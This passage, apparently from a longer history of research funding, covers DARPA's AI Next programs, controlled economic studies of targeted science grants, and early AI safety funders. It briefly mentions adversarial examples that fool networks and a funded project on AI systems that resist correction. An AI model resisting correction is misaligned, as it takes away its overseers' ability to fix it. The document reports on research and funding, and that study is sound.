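In September 2018 DARPA announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion over several years. The agency described the expert systems of the 1980s as the first wave of AI and statistical learning, including deep learning, as the second. AI Next would fund a third wave of machines that could understand context and adapt to new situations.

DARPA said that the money would go to "new and existing programs". Explainable AI and a program on continual learning had both started in 2017, so the campaign partly relabeled existing work. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much extra money researchers received. The individual programs are easier to assess because each was based on a specific claim about what deep learning could not do.

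#### Machine Common Sense

Gunning also started Machine Common Sense, which DARPA announced in October 2018. He thought AI systems failed in situations their designers had not foreseen because they lacked the basic knowledge of objects, people and places that almost everyone shares. The program followed two strategies and tested each differently.

One was to build systems that learned from experience as infants do. Psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke at Harvard had shown that babies look longer at seemingly impossible events, such as a toy that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. The program adapted this method by showing a system pairs of short scenes, one possible and one not, and testing whether it rated the impossible one as less plausible. In harder tests, it had to find objects and use them in simulated rooms. The program aimed for roughly the abilities of an 18-month-old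 child.

The other strategy was to acquire common sense by reading the web. DARPA used the Allen Institute for AI's question sets to measure progress. One set, HellaSwag, came out in 2019. Each question describes the start of an everyday scene and offers four possible endings. A program wrote the wrong endings, and the test's designers kept the ones that fooled other programs. People chose correctly 95.6 percent of the time, while the best model then available got fewer than half right.

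In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 95.3 percent. OpenAI had built it with investors' money and without a special module for common sense. The test was public, so some of its questions may have been in the training data, but later models have done well on many similar tests, and it would be hard to argue now that language models lack everyday knowledge. Default progress closed this part of the gap within the program's lifetime.

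One of DARPA's contractors, Yejin Choi's group at the Allen Institute and the University of Washington, had been training models on everyday facts written by paid workers, such as "if someone pays for a friend's coffee, the friend will feel grateful". By 2021 the group was using OpenAI's GPT-3 to write the facts instead. After a second model filtered out the bad ones, the collection was larger, more varied and more accurate than the one people had written. The group kept its topic but changed its method to use what industry had produced.

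Progress on the infant strategy has been slower and is harder to judge. With funding from the program, psychologists and computer scientists at New York University built a test of whether machines share babies' expectations about other people's goals, and reported in 2021 that standard deep-learning models failed it. In 2025 researchers at Meta trained a network to predict hidden parts of ordinary videos, and it picked out the impossible scene in 98 percent of pairs on an older test of intuitive physics. On a harder version that Meta released a few months later, most models did no better than chance, while people got almost everything right. General models have improved a great deal since then, so that result may already be out of date. As of 2026, it is still unknown whether a machine can acquire such knowledge from as little experience as an infant has. Language models do not answer this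 question, because they learn from more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes.

#### Lifelong Learning Machines

Hava Siegelmann, a computer scientist on leave from the University of Massachusetts, started DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines program in 2017. It addressed catastrophic forgetting, a problem psychologists had described in 1989. Training a neural network on a second task changes its weights, which tends to erase what it learned from the first.

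Researchers at Google DeepMind had already published one remedy by the time the program began. After a network learns task A, their method estimates how important each weight is to that task. While the network learns task B, the method adds a penalty for changing the important ones:

total error = error on B + (λ / 2) × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − aᵢ)²

Here wᵢ is the current value of a weight, aᵢ is its value after task A, Fᵢ is its importance to A, and λ sets how strongly the method protects performance on A. Weights that mattered little to A can still change freely.

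The program needed a way to compare systems that learned many tasks in sequence, so its evaluators at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory developed a set of measures, some of them ratios. Suppose a system scores 80 on task A, learns task B, and then scores 60 on A. Its backward transfer is 60/80, or 0.75, and any value below 1 means it has forgotten something. If it scores 20 on task B before learning either task, and 30 after learning only A, its forward transfer is 30/20, or 1.5, which means that learning A helped with B. Other measures compared the system with one trained on a single task. Teams worked in different simulated worlds, including StarCraft and a driving simulator, and ratios made their results roughly comparable. But the tasks differed in difficulty, so a high ratio in one world did not show that a method was better than a rival tested in another.

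Language models made the problem of forgetting less urgent without solving it. In 2020 OpenAI showed that GPT-3 could do many new tasks after seeing a few examples in its input. Learning this way doesn't change the model's weights, so the model keeps its earlier knowledge. In 2026, general models did well on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, which shows how far adaptation within a single session has come.

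What a model learns in this way is lost when the session ends, unless software saves it as notes for the next one. Developers still add lasting knowledge mostly by further training before they release a new version. Siegelmann had wanted machines that kept learning safely while in use, and that remains a research problem. The program gave people studying this problem money and a common set of measures when most of the field was working on other things, but they had been publishing on catastrophic forgetting before the program began.

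#### Robustness against deception

DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in 2019 to address adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a network makes a mistake. Researchers had known since 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network misidentify a picture. They had proposed many defenses, but most failed against attacks designed specifically for them. In 2020, for instance, four researchers broke 13 published defenses in a single paper. GARD sought defenses with a theoretical basis that would hold against many kinds of attack. No general defense existed when the program ended in 2024, and its most lasting products are tools for testing. Armory, from the contractor Two Six Technologies, runs attacks and defenses under the same conditions so that others can repeat the results. The nonprofit MITRE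 contributed more than 1,000 photographs of real scenes containing printed patches designed to fool object detectors. The program also supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free library of attacks and defenses that IBM released in 2018 and the Linux Foundation took over in 2020.

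## What controlled studies of research funding found, 2020–2026

Nobody appears to have tested a DARPA program in AI by comparing the researchers it funded with similar researchers it did not fund. Since 2020, economists and others who study science have made such comparisons for targeted funding in biomedicine, energy, physics and engineering, but not in AI. The closest case is a set of Swedish funding calls that included cybersecurity and big data.

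The results may therefore not fully apply to AI. A biologist who changes topic may need new animals and instruments, while a machine-learning researcher can often start with new data and code, so AI researchers probably cost less to move. But companies also compete for AI researchers, so a grant may have to be large to influence them. These studies have comparison groups, which the histories of DARPA's programs lack, so they provide some evidence on the hardest of the four tests, whether a change would have happened anyway.

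### Measuring a change of topic

Each study needs some way to tell how close a scientist's work is to the topic the funder chose. Nobody can read tens of thousands of papers for this purpose, so software does the comparison. Kyle Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used the method by which PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers, suggests related articles. The appendix to Myers's article explains that each term in a document gets a weight:

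weight of term j in document x = λⱼₓ × √(1 / fⱼ)

Here fⱼ is how frequent the term is in the literature as a whole, and λⱼₓ depends on how many times it occurs in the document. To compare two documents, the program multiplies their weights for each term and adds up the products:

similarity of a and b = Σⱼ (weight of j in a) × (weight of j in b)

Suppose "cell" has a frequency of 1 in 4, "biofilm" has a frequency of 1 in 400, and λ is 1 throughout. If a paper and a call both contain "cell", their score rises by 2 × 2 = 4, and if both contain "biofilm", it rises by 20 × 20 = 400. Shared rare terms count for much more because they identify the subject more precisely.

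Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, used a method that can match texts with few words in common. They tabulated the words in each paper, giving rare words more weight, then used a standard procedure to reduce the words to 200 topics, each combining words that tend to occur in the same papers. A paper on solar cells can score as similar to a call on photovoltaics because other papers use both terms. A scientist's score for a given year was the average similarity between the call and the papers they published in that year, the year before and the year after.

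Neither program can interpret the meaning of the text it processes. When Myers ran the US National Library of Medicine's indexing software on the abstract of his own article, it returned the term "Elasticity", which in the library's vocabulary is a mechanical property of materials. Relabeling is a more serious problem, because a scientist who puts the funder's vocabulary into an abstract will score as closer to the call even if the experiments have not changed.

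#### Application effects and funding effects

A rise in the winners' scores alone does not show that a call worked, because the whole field may have been moving the same way. Suppose an evaluator scores three groups of scientists from 0 to 1, a few years before a funder's call and again a few years after.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| Rejected applicants | 0.20 | 0.29 | +0.09 |
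| Scientists who did not apply | 0.15 | 0.17 | +0.02 |

Scientists who did not apply drifted 0.02 toward the topic. Rejected applicants moved 0.09, and the additional 0.07 is the application effect, the change that comes from applying, whatever the outcome. Winners moved 0.01 more than rejected applicants, which is the funding effect. A funder who looked only at its winners would report a gain of 0.10, although rejected applicants moved 0.09 without funding.

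Subtracting one group's change from another's is called difference in differences. It relies on the assumption that the groups would have changed equally without the call. That is doubtful in the example, because the applicants began closer to the topic than the non-applicants. Researchers therefore match the groups first, giving most weight to non-applicants whose careers and earlier papers resemble the applicants'. But they can match only on recorded information, which doesn't include what scientists were planning to do next.

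### The price of a new direction

Myers, an economist at Harvard, studied how much money it takes to get a scientist to change research direction. Biomedical scientists can choose between NIH's targeted calls and its open competitions. He paired roughly 140,000 scientists with the targeted calls they could have answered, which gave 20.2 million pairs. The scientist applied in about one pair out of 1,800.

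For each pair of scientist and call, he had the similarity between the call and the scientist's earlier papers, and the money on offer. More money also attracts more rivals, which lowers everyone's chance of winning, so he estimated how many rivals each scientist would expect. He predicted each person's chance of applying from the money and the similarity, then added up the chances of all the others. Money looked more important once he allowed for rivals, but similarity still mattered much more. In one version of the calculation, one standard deviation more similarity was associated with a higher chance of applying, by 17.5 in 10,000, compared with 4.1 in 10,000 for one standard deviation more money.

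Most people who answer a call for research already do very similar work. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that having work in the top percentile of similarity to the call has roughly 100 times as much effect on whether a researcher applies as having work at the 80th percentile.

Scientists would need about a fourfold increase in expected funding (the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of getting it) to take on a project one standard deviation further from their earlier work. This estimate comes from comparing how strongly they respond to money with how strongly they respond to a project's similarity to that work.

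One standard deviation is a small change of direction. Myers illustrates it with a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in monkeys would be closer than average to that work, and a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be about an average distance from it. The fourfold increase produces a shift equal to the difference between those two projects. All three are vaccine studies in the same animal, and an outsider might not think the team had changed direction.

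#### Why moving costs so much

Equipment is part of the reason scientists stay in their fields, since single instruments in a biomedical laboratory often cost more than $100,000. Scientists also know a great deal about their own subject and little about the next one, and many like what they do. Other scientists can also stand in the way. Myers mentions research on fields where a prominent scientist died unexpectedly and people from neighboring fields then moved in, though no funder had paid them to. Something about the established group had apparently kept them out, and more grant money might not have overcome it.

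Myers also used the size of NIH awards to look for evidence that changing topics is difficult. If scientists could switch easily, they would move to whichever competition paid better until it no longer did. A lasting difference in awards therefore suggests that targeted calls take more effort to enter. First-year awards under targeted calls were about 9 percent larger than under open ones. When he compared awards to the same person, using 529 scientists who had won more than once, the difference was about 22 percent.

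The estimates may overstate the cost of changing direction. NIH staff told Myers that they write targeted calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas in which the agency has no active grants. Scientists may have neglected some of these areas because they seemed dull or unpromising, and would want extra money to work on them even if they already had the skills.

Myers's estimate may also err in the opposite direction. He measured how far applicants had moved by comparing their proposals with their earlier papers, but scientists have more reason to use the funder's language in a proposal than in any other document. If some of the apparent movement was only a change in wording, a real change in research costs more than he estimated. He has no way to tell how far the two errors cancel.

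Targeted calls often left applicants a wide choice of topics. Members of Congress regularly ask NIH for research on particular diseases, and after the 2016 Zika outbreak the virus appeared in both a spending bill and a targeted call. But the call, "Countermeasures Against Select Pathogens," also covered many other viruses and bacteria, so a scientist already working on one of those could apply without studying Zika.

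#### Whether targeted grants are worth the extra money

Myers's conclusion changed between drafts. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces an early abstract, which estimated that shifting a scientist's research by one standard deviation would cost an extra $1 million a year and found the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research "quite similar". The published abstract omits the dollar figure and says that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue those grants.

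The offset therefore comes from who applies, and it does not show that scientists do better work after being persuaded to change topic. Myers's appendix also shows no clear difference in the prestige of the journals where winners of targeted and open grants published. The price of changing topic is the more secure finding, since it was about fourfold in both versions.

### Winners and losers in Sweden

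Myers's main calculation concerns the decision to apply, while Mancuso and Broström tracked applicants' research afterward. The Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, which spends about $63 million a year on science, engineering and medicine, gave them the records of 21 targeted calls from 2011 to 2018, including failed applications. The records covered 1,234 applications from 931 scientists, and 152 won.

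For comparison, they identified scientists in Sweden who had published in each call's subject areas at about the same time, typically some 6,000 per call. They then matched applicants with non-applicants on seniority, gender, the number and standing of their publications, earlier applications to the foundation, and how similar their papers were to the call in each of the five years before it.

Over the five years after a funding call, applicants moved toward its topic by 0.123 standard deviations more than similar scientists who had not applied. Rejected applicants alone moved 0.116 more than non-applicants. Winners moved 0.016 less than rejected applicants, a difference small enough to be due to chance. There was therefore an effect from applying but no sign of an additional effect from receiving funding.

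The application effect is small. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.12 standard deviations would move a scientist from the median to about the 55th percentile. But seven of every eight applicants were rejected, so if the effect is real, most of the shift the foundation caused was among people it never funded, and a study of its grantees would have missed that shift.

#### Checking for a hidden funding effect

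Mancuso and Broström had expected winners to move more, so they considered how their measure might have missed an effect of the money. Winners can hire students and postdocs, who might write many papers on loosely related subjects. Those papers would lower a winner's average similarity even if the winner also wrote several papers directly on the call's topic. But winners and rejected applicants did not differ significantly in the number of papers they published, so this kind of dilution is unlikely to explain the result.

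Funded research might also take more than five years to appear in print. If so, the gap between applicants and non-applicants should have been widening near the end of the period, but it leveled off from the third year. Some rejected applicants may also have put in too little effort to be a fair comparison. The foundation screens applications and sends about half to outside reviewers. Applicants who reached outside review moved slightly more than those who did not, but the overall pattern was the same.

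In a finer breakdown, young men who won moved away from the call's topic compared with those who lost. Mancuso and Broström suggest that these winners may have gone on to the "next thing". This finding is tentative, because the main estimate is only weakly significant and they tested many characteristics at once, so some would look important by chance.

The finding that winning a grant had no effect is also less certain than the finding that applying had one. With only 152 winners, a modest difference could have gone undetected. Rejected applicants may also have found money elsewhere for the same project, in which case the comparison shows what this foundation's grant added to the other money available in Sweden. Winning might matter much more in a field with no other funders.

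#### How a rejected proposal could change research

Mancuso and Broström think that applying changes people, because applicants have to read about the call's topic, develop a project and find partners, and they keep the ideas and contacts even if they lose. They cite a 2019 study by Ayoubi and colleagues of 775 applicants to Sinergia, a Swiss program for interdisciplinary research. Applicants published more and gained new co-authors whether or not they won. Because Sinergia did not prescribe topics, the study supports the idea that applying matters but does not show that it changes a scientist's subject.

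NIH's rules also allow a scientist who loses in a targeted call to revise the proposal and submit it to an open competition. Myers notes that the agency's data do not link the two applications, so a revised proposal that wins funding looks like an ordinary open grant.

On this account, a targeted grant resembles a prize. It rewards the winners for already being well placed, and it prompts others to try.

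### Were the applicants already on their way?

The Swedish result may have a simpler explanation. Scientists who were already turning toward a topic would be the ones to apply to a call about it, and they would have kept going whether the foundation funded them, rejected them or had never issued the call. Winners and losers would then move alike and non-applicants would lag behind, as Mancuso and Broström found. In that case, the 0.07 in the invented example would reflect who applies rather than an effect of the call on what scientists study.

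Their best evidence against this is that the matched applicants and non-applicants showed no detectable difference in trend in the five years before each call. If applicants had long been turning toward the topic, their papers should have shown it.

However, papers lag behind the research they report. A scientist who took up a new subject a year before the call might publish nothing on it until a year after, so the change would seem to follow the call. Matching on earlier publications cannot remove this problem, and Mancuso and Broström acknowledge that the groups may have differed in unpublished work. The leveling off after three years doesn't show whether the call caused the change, because work already under way and a single burst of new ideas after the call would both add to the gap for a few years and then stop.

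They also argue that a targeted call leaves applicants less scope to propose existing work than an open one. This is hard to accept given the titles of the Swedish calls, which include "Applied mathematics", "Software-Intensive Systems" and "Materials Science research". Almost any materials scientist could have answered the materials science call with existing work. A few others, such as the call on extracting metals from raw materials, were narrower, and it would help to know whether applicants changed their research more in response to those.

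Mancuso and Broström report the same result in the published version, *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (2026), but do not claim to have "definitively disentangled" the effect of the call from the selection of applicants. The working paper had concluded that merely issuing the call stimulated new ideas. The later caution is right. Myers found that scientists decide whether to apply mainly by how similar a call is to their work, which is a strong reason to expect selection. However, Myers measured similarity to work scientists had already published, and Mancuso and Broström matched on that.

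An evaluator could distinguish the two readings by studying a call whose topic nobody could have foreseen, or by notifying only a random subset of eligible scientists about a call. None of the studies from these years did either. For now, the application effect of 0.12 is best treated as an upper estimate of what the call caused, since the exact share is unknown.

### After the grant ends

To steer a field, a program's effect also has to last. According to Mancuso and Broström, Myers found that winners of targeted NIH grants at first published papers closer to the call's topic than losing applicants did, but that the difference faded within about five years.

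Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, report a similar pattern in Britain. They studied 10,475 grantees in physics, engineering and bioscience, matching recipients of thematic (targeted) grants with recipients of "responsive-mode" (open) ones. Everyone compared had won money, so a difference between the groups would come from the theme. The recipients of thematic grants drifted back toward their earlier topics when the funding ended.

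RoRI found that winners' work as a whole in Norway and Switzerland shifted about as much under targeted grants as under open ones, so there was little extra change that could fade. The conference abstract *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, which seems to describe the same project, covers more than 10,000 grants from 100 targeted programs and more than 80,000 from 70 non-targeted ones, and includes the Danish Novo Nordisk Foundation as a third funder. The researchers use software to sort the papers into many narrow topics, then compare each winner's topics before and after the award.

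A grant can produce distinctive papers and still hardly change a scientist's overall output. A senior scientist with several grants might publish 20 papers over five years, four of them from the targeted grant. Even if all four are on a subject new to the laboratory, the other 80 percent are on the same subjects as before. When the grant ends and the student who wrote the four papers leaves, the laboratory may stop working on the new subject.

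Targeted and open grants led to similar amounts of change, but their effects on the field may still differ. Scientists with open grants may move in all directions, while those with targeted grants move toward the funder's topic. Assessing the effect on the field therefore requires evidence of where scientists moved as well as how much.

Measures based on the call's text have a related weakness over long periods, because the text stays fixed while the subject it describes changes. For example, researchers in DARPA's message-understanding tests started by filling in forms from news reports, and some went on to find names in text. If an evaluator had scored them against the original instructions, they would have seemed to be drifting away, although they were developing what the tests had started. So a fall in similarity after five or ten years may mean that scientists went back to their old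 subjects, or that they made progress on the new one. Madsen and Nielsen's comparison with open grants reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Energy research and newcomers

The clearest evidence that a funder can change what scientists study comes from American energy research. In *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, David Popp and colleagues compared the publications of scientists who had won Department of Energy or NSF grants with those of matched scientists who had not. After the award, the winners' research became more similar to the grant's topic than the matched scientists' research did.

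The effect was largest for the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), a Department of Energy agency modeled on DARPA. ARPA-E explicitly tries to bring new scientists into clean energy. General calls like those from NSF's traditional directorates had a smaller effect. Popp and colleagues conclude that an agency can attract researchers to a topic if it sets out to do so.

ARPA-E may show more movement partly because it recruits outsiders, who start further from its topics. On the invented scale, a battery researcher who starts at 0.28 and joins a battery project at 0.30 has moved only 0.02, while a chemist who starts at 0.05 and joins the same project has moved 0.25. That difference is partly arithmetic, but it is also what a funder pays for when it wants to build a field. ARPA-E also manages its projects more closely than NSF does, as DARPA does, and this could keep researchers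 on topic. The comparison of programs can't show which of these factors mattered, or whether ARPA-E found scientists who were already looking for a way into energy.

The Sloan Foundation, which had supported cognitive science four decades earlier, funded this research. Its description of the grant raises an issue that studies of a single topic usually ignore. Established scientists who switch to the funder's priority speed up progress there but leave their old subjects with fewer researchers. A full account of a program's effect on science would have to subtract the loss to those subjects, though it matters little to a funder concerned only with the new topic.

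### Why the results differ

Winning a grant changed what scientists worked on in the United States but had no detectable effect in Sweden. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from the studies' different comparison groups.

| Study | Whom it compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Myers | Scientists who answered NIH calls with those who could have | A small move costs a fourfold rise in expected funding |
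| Mancuso and Broström | Winners, rejected applicants and matched non-applicants in Sweden | Winners and losers moved alike, and more than non-applicants |
| Madsen and Nielsen | British winners of thematic grants with winners of open ones | Grantees drifted back after the funding ended |
| RoRI | Winners' full output under targeted and open grants | Little change, and about as much under either |
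| Popp and colleagues | US grant winners with matched scientists | Winners moved toward the topic, most of all under ARPA-E |

Popp and colleagues compared winners with scientists who had not won, which in the invented example would give 0.10 minus 0.02, or 0.08. Mancuso and Broström tested the funding effect by comparing winners with rejected applicants, which would give 0.01. An evaluator could correctly report either number from the same table. The Swedish winners also moved more than non-applicants, as the American winners did. But the American comparison did not include a group of rejected applicants, so nobody can tell from it how much of the movement the money caused.

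The studies also compared papers with different things. The Swedish study used the wording of the call. Popp and colleagues used the topic of the grant, which for a general NSF call presumably means the winner's own proposal, since such a call sets no topic. Scientists would be expected to publish papers that resemble their own proposals, and those papers can still be some way from what the funder asked for.

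The length of a study also explains some of the disagreement. A study that stops while the grant is running will find more steering than one that continues for several years afterward. In the example, an evaluator might find winners at 0.30 in the third year and at 0.22 in the eighth. The drift that Madsen and Nielsen reported and the fading effect that Myers reported suggest that this would be common, though the Swedish applicants showed no sign of returning within five years.

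It is harder to say how much the programs' aims explain. ARPA-E looked for newcomers and found them, while the Swedish foundation issued broad calls in areas where many local scientists already worked. But the NIH calls that Myers studied were meant to fill gaps, and they still drew mainly scientists whose work was close to the topic. Wanting newcomers is evidently not enough to attract them, and a program may have to choose its grantees with that aim in mind.

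#### What publications leave out

All of these studies rely heavily on published papers and follow people who already have a publication record. Mancuso and Broström point out that they studied only the lead applicants and that junior colleagues should be studied separately. A student who picks a first topic because a grant paid for the position is not counted as a scientist who changed direction. DARPA's AI programs seem to have had much of their effect through such people, from the students at ARPA's university centers to Koller's doctoral students. The controlled studies are therefore better evidence on whether existing researchers change topics than on whether newcomers enter a field.

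Studies that track only publications also miss people who leave academic research. In such a study, a robotics researcher who went from the desert races to Google's car project would seem to have stopped working on the subject. RoRI acknowledges that it looked only at publications. This limitation matters more in AI than in most of the fields in these studies, because AI companies hire so many researchers and have become less willing to publish their work.

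### What scientists say they change

Interviews can reveal decisions that publications don't record, and they suggest that scientists change their proposals more readily than their research. The sociologist Laudel, who distinguished strategies for getting money from changes in research content, finds that scientists respond to funders largely by choosing where to apply and how to present a project, and are less willing to give up a line of work. The Copenhagen scientist who spoke of "twisting" a project to fit a foundation was describing the same behavior.

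This agrees with Myers's finding about the cost of changing research direction, since rewriting a proposal takes a few weeks, while changing direction can take years and require a new laboratory. It is also a reason to trust measures based on papers more than those based on proposals, although a funder's vocabulary can influence abstracts too.

Many scientists are proud of their independence and may understate how far money has influenced them, while text-matching software will tend to overstate it when people change their words. Coburn, who interviewed biomedical researchers, points out that it can also be hard to define a new direction. In biomedicine, targeting research has mostly meant targeting diseases, some of which get far more research than others relative to the harm they do. A scientist can often carry the same technique from one disease to another, which is a new direction if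 one looks at the disease but not if one looks at the technique. Software that compares words will measure some mixture of the two.

The interviews also suggest how both readings of the Swedish result could be partly true. One Copenhagen scientist said that a group with ten projects under way puts forward the ones that suit a call. In that sense, the group was already doing the work it proposes. But applying means planning a project in detail and finding partners for it, and the group may then push that project ahead of the others even after a rejection. The call would then have changed the order in which the work got done. In the published record, this would look just like the application effect that Mancuso and Broström measured, and only someone who had seen the list of ten projects beforehand could tell the difference.

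## The first funders of AI safety research, 2015–2023

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, for example by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The field's first funders were mostly charities with a few million dollars to spend. The evidence about what they achieved comes from award announcements, one candid review by a funder, and several counts of papers.

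### The Future of Life Institute's call

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run nonprofit in Boston, held a conference on the future of AI and published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk then promised FLI $10 million, and it issued a targeted call for proposals. Nearly 300 applicants responded, and 37 teams won a planned total of about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and is now named Coefficient Giving, supplied $1,186,000 of this after concluding that Musk's money would not cover all the good proposals.

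The grants were small. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts the first round at $6.5 million, or about $176,000 a project, often spread over three years. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), FLI told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 had a better chance. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, possibly for this reason, and the winners included little work on deep learning. This turned out to be a serious gap, since nearly all the systems safety researchers now study are deep networks.

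Myers estimated that biomedical scientists want about four times the expected funding for even a small change of direction. An FLI applicant had roughly a one-in-eight chance of a grant that would not pay for a full-time graduate student. Such a call was likely to attract researchers already close to the topic, and several project descriptions fit that expectation. One team, studying how to build AI systems that do not resist correction, offered to "continue our preliminary efforts" on two of its three main problems. Another team, working on software that writes programs from a user's examples, described its subject as "valid behavior", and validity was a heading in the research agenda that FLI had published with its call. The team's plan to have the software work out what a user means, as a human listener would, may have been new, but the description does not show whether the researchers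 would have pursued it without the grant.

#### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy published its doubts about one of its own grants, which funders seldom do. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) came out a year and a half after the projects began. The update relies heavily on the judgment of Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the call for proposals and had since joined Open Philanthropy. FLI's staff saw the text before publication.

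Dewey thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked promising and seemed unlikely to have happened without the call. He was less sure about the remaining groups. At least some of the six projects on policy and strategy would probably have gone ahead regardless, as would many of the eight that went to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and that already took AI risk seriously. By this estimate, the call was clearly responsible for promising research in only about a quarter of its projects. Dewey said he had not evaluated the projects in depth.

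Grantees reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops they had organized or attended. Open Philanthropy treated these counts as a rough guide to how many researchers had encountered the ideas, and they cannot measure more than that. Open Philanthropy had also grown more worried about proposals that only nominally concern safety and in practice "continue other work that the researchers would have carried out anyway". It was making the relabeling charge about its own program. It did not name the projects, to protect the grantees' reputations, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

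The careers of some well-known grantees fit the same mixed picture:

- Paul Christiano, who proposed to study systems that act as a human overseer would have wanted, had written about such problems for years. He later joined OpenAI and helped develop a method for training models on human preferences that companies now use widely.
- Owain Evans, who worked on inferring human preferences from behavior, stayed in safety research and runs a safety nonprofit.
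- Thomas Dietterich, a coauthor of the DARPA history, said that his grant would launch work on "unknown unknowns". He had already studied how to detect anomalies in data under a DARPA program, and he went on publishing on the subject.
- Manuela Veloso, whose project was about robots that explain their decisions, left Carnegie Mellon in 2018 to lead AI research at the bank JPMorgan Chase.

These people are a poor sample because their careers are easy to follow. Nobody appears to have checked all 37 teams, or the 260 or so applicants who were rejected. If applying changes researchers more than winning does, as the Swedish results suggest, the rejected applicants matter more. GiveWell feared the opposite effect, and it added money partly because rejection might discourage talented people from working on safety at all.

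The call may also have influenced other funders. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and grantee, persuaded NSF to include similar language in one of its own calls. An NSF official had contacted him partly because of FLI's open letter. Open Philanthropy also suspected a link to DARPA's Explainable AI program but had no specific evidence.

### University centers and doctoral fellows

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave Russell about $5.6 million over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and in 2021 it promised about $11 million more. The first grant was nearly as large as FLI's entire first round. It could fund students for a whole doctorate, and new students have no earlier topic to give up. Two of the center's early students still work on safety: Dylan Hadfield-Menell leads an alignment group at MIT, and Rohin Shah works at Google DeepMind. But these examples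 include only people who stayed in the field. A fair test would compare, over time, every student who joined the center with students of similar record who went elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy also funded doctoral students directly. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, records the first seven in *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*. They were chosen from more than 180 applicants and were to receive about $1.1 million over five years. Competition then became much harder, and Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* lists four fellows from 397 applicants. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* names eleven more, bringing the five classes to about 40 people and close to $9 million.

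The selection criteria make any effect on the fellows' topics hard to measure. Besides academic excellence and careful reasoning, the judges looked for an interest in making AI's long-term impact "a central focus of their research", so they chose students who already leaned toward the topic.

Even so, the fellows went in different directions. Dan Hendrycks, from the 2020 class, founded the Center for AI Safety, and his classmate Ethan Perez went on to lead safety research at Anthropic. Noam Brown, from 2018, joined OpenAI and worked on the reasoning models that beat the first ARC puzzles. Aidan Gomez, from 2019, cofounded Cohere, which builds language models. The award announcements don't cover the fellows' later careers. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* collects the careers of more than 600 alumni, but of other programs, such as MATS, which matches newcomers with experienced safety researchers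 for a few months. It deliberately covers programs whose graduates were expected to take safety jobs, and it draws partly on LinkedIn profiles, where people list some fellowships more often than others. A high share of alumni in safety jobs would therefore be weak evidence of what the programs changed.

### Cooperation and guarantees

Two later funders approached researchers through established academic subjects. The Cooperative AI Foundation began in 2021 with a $15 million philanthropic commitment. It supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people, for example by making credible promises or avoiding conflicts that leave everyone worse off. Game theorists and researchers on multi-agent systems had studied these problems for decades. One recipient, Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon, had won prizes for combining game theory with AI long before the foundation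 existed.

Such a funder can easily relabel a field by accident. It can also usefully get researchers like Conitzer to apply old methods to the kinds of AI agents that companies are now building. Only comparing the grantees' papers from before and after 2021 could show which happened.

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program was the first of these efforts to come from a government. NSF published the call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), in February 2023. *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research* says that the $20 million program took a year to negotiate and that the call was broad, as NSF's usually are. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million for NSF to pass on to the projects. NSF announced the first awards that autumn, worth $10.9 million. ExecutiveGov counted 11 projects, so the average grant was close to $1 million, more than five times FLI's average.

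Several of the projects looked for ways to guarantee that a system stays within set limits during reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error. Control engineers and specialists in software verification had worked on such guarantees for years, often for robots and cars, so they were well placed to win awards. The controlled studies from other fields give reason to expect that many of them proposed what they were already doing. A study of the program could test this, since NSF knows who applied and publishes summaries of its awards. The projects are recent enough that any lasting effect would only now be starting to show.

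### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Larger language models usually do better at almost everything. In June 2022, a group of researchers including Perez offered up to $250,000 for tasks at which models instead get worse as they grow. According to *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners*, such tasks might reveal where training encourages behavior that people do not want. Entrants submitted test questions, which the organizers ran on models of many sizes.

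In one winning task, a model reads about a bet and judges whether taking it was a sound decision, given the odds. The prompt first shows a few examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost. The real question then describes a bad bet that happened to win. Larger models were more likely to pick up the pattern in the examples and judge by the outcome.

The contest lasted four months and, as *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports, attracted 99 submissions. Eleven won prizes, all at the lowest of the three levels. Some of the results then stopped holding as a result of default progress. Before the end of 2022, Google researchers reported that performance on most of the first winning tasks recovered in their largest model. The organizers objected that Google had changed some of the tasks, for instance by adding a worked example to the prompt, which gave the model a strong hint. But OpenAI's GPT-4,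 released in March 2023, also did well on the betting task.

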